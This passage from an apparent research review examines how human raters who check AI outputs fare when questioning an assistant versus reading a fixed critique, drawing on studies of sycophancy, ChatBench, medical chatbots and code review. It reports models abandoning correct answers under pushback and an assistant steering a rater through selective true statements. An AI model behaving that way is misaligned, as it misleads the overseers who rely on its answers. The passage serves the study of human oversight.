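Kim and Khashabi advise anyone who wants to correct a model to start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. In their experiment, models gave up 45% of their right answers when the opposing reasoning came in a follow-up message, but only 31% when they saw the same reasoning in a side-by-side comparison. They also gave up fewer of their wrong answers (56% instead of 66%), but this drop was smaller, so their choices became more accurate on balance.

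After a restart, the rater has to present both answers neutrally, or the sycophancy may return. Restarting also does little to stop the assistant from steering the rater, because a model can repeat the same error in both chats, as happened with the question about Lewin's experiment.

#### A verdict before the chat

Buçinca and colleagues' work supports having raters commit to a verdict first. All of Rahman and colleagues' judges did so, but many still gave up right answers. Initial confidence protected them only partly. In consultancies, judges who began with the right answer changed to the wrong one 27% of the time if they were more than 70% confident, and 41% of the time if their confidence was 40% or less. As in Recchia and colleagues' web-research experiment, everyone gave a first verdict, so the effect of doing so remains unknown.

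Recording a rater's verdict both before and after the conversation also lets a developer see where the conversation changed the rater's mind and send those cases to a second rater. With only the final verdict, the developer can't tell a rater whom the assistant talked out of the right answer from one who never had it.

#### One text or many conversations

A fixed critique can also mislead raters, as the wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' study did. But all raters read the same critique, so an expert can check and correct it once, before any of them see it. If a hundred raters question an assistant, they produce a hundred different conversations, and checking each answer before the rater reads it would interrupt the chat.

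Because all the raters read the same critique, a false statement that the expert misses pushes them all in the same direction, and a majority vote won't remove the error. Separate conversations may reduce this problem, but the weighted vote in Bowman and colleagues' experiment suggests that they may not remove it.

Developers can also audit large numbers of conversations afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from their 2025 experiments, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). Developers could use such an audit to find verdicts that rested on false claims and have those outputs judged again. The audit would be less likely to catch an assistant that steered the rater by saying only true things about clause 14.

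## What asking demands of the rater

An honest assistant removes the danger of deliberate persuasion but leaves the rater with the work of asking. In the contract example, this work had five steps. A fixed critique takes over some of them:

| Step | What Ben had to do | What a fixed critique does instead | What it leaves to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect a weak point | Think of the right to leave, not price or delivery | Names the points to check | Any flaw it omits |
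| Put it into words | Ask whether another clause limits the right | States the problem | Working out what a vague criticism means |
| Supply the context | Make clear which sentence and contract he meant | Uses what the developer gave the model | Facts that only the rater knows |
| Judge the reply | Notice that clause 14 did not settle the matter | Nothing | Checking each criticism without being able to ask about it |
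| Decide whether to go on | Ask a second question | Stops at a point fixed beforehand | Deciding whether to search further |

The first three steps must all succeed before the rater has anything useful to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a rater gets each step right 80% of the time for a given flaw. One question then brings up the flaw with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. A critique that mentions 60% of such flaws would do better. Follow-up questions give the rater more chances, but they don't help a rater who never suspects the flawed clause.

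### Suspecting a weak point

People seem to question a model less when it produces a finished piece of work. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which its model Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a program, with other conversations. Users who received artifacts gave more direction; for example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

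The sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, and 12.3% of them contained artifacts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*. The differences are small, and some users may have checked their artifacts outside the chat, for instance by running the program. Still, raters judge this kind of output.

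A critique does this first step for the rater, but it can also keep the rater from doing it themselves. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code. In one condition, they started from a ChatGPT review and could discard its comments, reword them or add their own. According to the summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), the developers concentrated on the places the AI review pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. McAleese and colleagues' experiment with CriticGPT had suggested this effect but could not establish it.

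### Wording the question and supplying the context

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how accuracy changes when people have to put a question to a model themselves. They asked participants to answer 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the benchmark that Bowman and colleagues had used, with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants had to send at least one message per question and could not copy and paste the text, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind but has not seen it written down.

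The dataset contains 7,336 conversations. The results below come from the main study, which paid its 650 participants a small bonus for each right answer. A different group of people used each model, so there are two columns for people alone. When tested alone, the models received the full question and all the options, and could reason freely before answering.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone | Llama alone | People with Llama |
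|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In maths and physics, GPT-4o made people far more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in these subjects. GPT-4o's average lead of 25 percentage points over Llama shrank to 9 when people used the models.

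The model's prompt also affects this comparison. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, it scored only about 50% on high-school maths, and people who used it seemed to improve on its score by 20 points. A deference baseline is fair only if the model can answer as it normally would.

The figures for people with a model come from participants who went straight to the chat. Other participants recorded their own answer first. Compared with those who went straight to the chat, they did about equally well with GPT-4o and about three points better with Llama, though the Llama difference could be due to chance. Few studies have tested having people commit to a verdict before they get help, and this one suggests that any benefit is small.

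#### Where the accuracy went

To find out why people did worse than GPT-4o, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that it had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the participant still chose a wrong answer. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, so in most cases the participant had no right answer from it to accept or reject.

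Participants often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number that a maths problem needed. In 69% of the failed conversations with GPT-4o, the first real message was not a close restatement of the original question. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to two-thirds of all conversations in the study may have started the same way. GPT-4o also did the classifying. But if a model answers the full question correctly 50 times out of 50 and then usually fails to give the answer in a chat, it has almost certainly received a worse question.

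Rewording sometimes helped. Chang and colleagues also examined questions that the model almost always got wrong alone but that a participant answered correctly after a chat. The model had given the right answer in nearly half of these conversations. In the rest, the participant chose the right answer through knowledge, reasoning or luck.

#### Patients who consult a chatbot

Bean and colleagues found a much larger loss in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that study identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer ones.

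Hua and colleagues argue that tests of medical models usually begin with a clear description of the problem, while patients often begin with a vague or misleading one. In July 2026 they tested recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four written cases. Nine of the twelve first replies included advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

One imaginary patient wrote about vomiting and suspected food poisoning. Later messages revealed diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together suggested a possible emergency. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. When instructed to ask questions before advising, the models held back advice in all twelve first replies, but only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The test used no real patients and ran each case only once per condition,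 so it can't show how much accuracy people would gain.

The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with warnings and questions. A rater's first question may matter in the same way. Someone who asks whether a contract summary reads well might get an answer about its style and never get to clause 3.

Doctors deal with vague complaints by questioning the patient. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients. A rater who questions an assistant is in the opposite position, because the rater has to ask the questions but knows less than the assistant.

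Raters have one advantage over patients because the output and its source are usually documents, which a developer can give to the assistant automatically. In the illustration above, this would raise the chance that a question brings up the flaw from 51% to 64%, compared with 60% for the critique. It would not remove the whole loss, though. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment could send the model the original question by pressing a button, and they still scored lower than the model.

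### Judging the reply and knowing when to stop

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the first three steps. In March 2024, they showed 600 people without medical training a real patient's description of symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice and chose again. Half saw ChatGPT's reply to a question the researchers had written, and the other half saw the result from Ada, an app that assesses symptoms.

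ChatGPT's advice left accuracy almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after), while Ada's raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. Judging a reply may therefore be difficult even for people who don't have to ask for it. But ChatGPT's advice may also have been too inaccurate to help much, since earlier work by Kopka and others had found that language models were at best slightly more accurate than lay people on such decisions.

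Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations were inconsistent. A critique can supply sources just as well as a chat can, but a chat gives raters more chances to draw out inconsistencies if they keep asking.

Many people don't ask a second question. In pilot tests for *ChatBench*, participants tended to accept the model's first answer to college maths questions, which were too hard for most of them. The judges who stopped after one round in Michael and colleagues' debates made a similar mistake. Raters who can't assess the first answer would gain the most from asking another question, but they are also the least likely to know what to ask.

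A long reply can also end a conversation too early. Hua and colleagues give an example from July 2026 in which ChatGPT answered the message about vomiting with a long list of advice and asked about major medical conditions only at the end. A sick person might close the chat before reaching that question.

### What reviewers chose at work

Reviewing a colleague's code is close to a rater's job. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) observed ten employees of the company WirelessCar, mostly software developers, as each reviewed two sets of proposed changes to the company's code. For one set, an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a summary and a list of possible problems before the person started. For the other, the assistant responded only when the person asked it something.

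Most participants preferred to have the review in advance, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some also favoured it for small, low-risk changes, where they were happy to let the AI do most of the work. Those who liked the silent assistant would use it for code they knew well, or when they wanted to keep full control. This fits the five steps, because newcomers need someone to point out weak points that people who know the code can suspect themselves.

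Participants could ask follow-up questions about the advance review, so the study compared a critique plus chat with chat alone. With the silent assistant, the researchers encouraged them to ask specific questions rather than request an overall summary, which would have been an easy way to start. One participant who was dissatisfied with the replies wondered whether their own questions were the problem.

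The researchers did not measure how many problems people found, so the preference is not evidence about accuracy. One participant worried about the advance review because "maybe I could miss something else", and the experiment with 29 developers gives the same reason for concern. Another suggested that the assistant first summarise the code, and that the person then look for problems before asking the assistant whether there are any more. That way, the person would search before seeing the assistant's list.

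### Who asks well

Riedl and Weidmann found that rating accurately and questioning well are different skills, so the most accurate raters may not make the best questioners. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that their statistical model fitted the data better when it treated people's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with an AI as separate traits.

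People with a better *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, did better than others when working with the AI, but not when working alone. Someone who can imagine what information the assistant lacks is probably more likely to provide it. The estimated benefit of the AI for people with no measured theory of mind was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide.

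Raters' experience may matter too. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on human-AI collaboration, found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI help than other participants. Many of the experiments on questioning, including *ChatBench*, used crowdworkers, so their results may understate what professional raters could do. But crowdworkers and other participants also tend to do different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, and the meta-analysis covers far more than rating.

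### Ways to lower the demand

#### Questions written for the rater

An assistant can take over the first two steps by suggesting questions. Recchia and colleagues' list of research questions did not help, and professionals have also had doubts about such questions. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a tool that predicts how well back pain treatments will work. Alongside its predictions, the tool displayed questions, such as whether the patient's age, 47, was relevant.

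The specialists did not expect the questions to help them much, because they already considered some of the factors routinely and thought others unimportant. But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, and for less experienced colleagues. In their view, a good question concerns something outside standard reasoning and is one the person can answer and act on. Its timing and the effort it takes also matter.

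Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, and a few referred to data missing from the patients' records, such as haemoglobin levels. A question like this can mislead a rater without asserting anything, because it implies that the missing data matter.

Turning an explanation into a question may make people think more for themselves. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. People who saw questions based on the AI's analysis recognised flawed statements better than those who saw its explanations or had no help. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before deciding.

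But the AI in this experiment was always right, so its questions pointed towards real flaws. A system that missed the flaw would have directed attention elsewhere, and a reader may be less wary of a question than of a claim. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the method to designers. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

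A fixed text can also answer a question that the reader hasn't asked. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that predicted which choice a person would probably make and explained how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' decision-making skills more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and did not reduce the accuracy of their decisions. For Ben, such a text might begin, "You may think clause 14 settles this." The text would be less useful to a rater with an unusual misunderstanding.

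#### Practice with feedback

Even with training, raters still have to choose which questions to ask. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see when people with an AI do better than either alone. When participants were given explanations, they and the AI together tended to do better than the stronger partner alone if participants also learned whether their answers were right, and worse if they did not. The reanalysis compared separate studies that also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the difference.

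The two sandwiching experiments show the same contrast, but Bowman and colleagues' participants barely improved as they received feedback, so feedback probably explains little of the difference.

A developer could give raters feedback by including some outputs with known flaws. This takes rating time, and raters may learn to find planted flaws that differ from real ones. They may also learn the habits of one assistant, which can change with the next version.

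#### A system that puts small questions to the rater

In the system by Zhou and colleagues, a model asks users about the website they want, and two parts of the design helped it succeed. In the document's section on the website's main functions, the share of users' wishes met rose by about five percentage points when the system limited users to simple choices, and by another twelve when it let earlier answers shape later questions.

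One real user, a non-expert, also tried the system on ten websites, and the documents matched the intended requirements better as the system asked more questions. The researchers then had a model build complete websites from some of the documents. By a language model's scores, the share of wishes met rose from 34% with documents written without any questions to 66% with the system's documents. By the scores of human judges, who rated only the websites that ran successfully, it rose from 45% to 52%.

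When the system asks the questions, the person gives up control over which topics come up. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer affects the questions that follow. They also trained a version of the system by penalising it whenever users replied that they didn't care about a question. This improved the documents, but the same penalty could be harmful in rating, because a rater who has never heard of minimum terms might not care about the one question that would expose the error.

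Applying the system to finished outputs would require a new design. The new system might show Ben a passage from the contract beside each of the summary's ten sentences and ask whether the two agree. He would no longer have to think of the right to leave, word a question or find the contract's text. But if the model had overlooked clause 3, the system would show him clause 14 beside the tenth sentence, and he would correctly answer that they agree.
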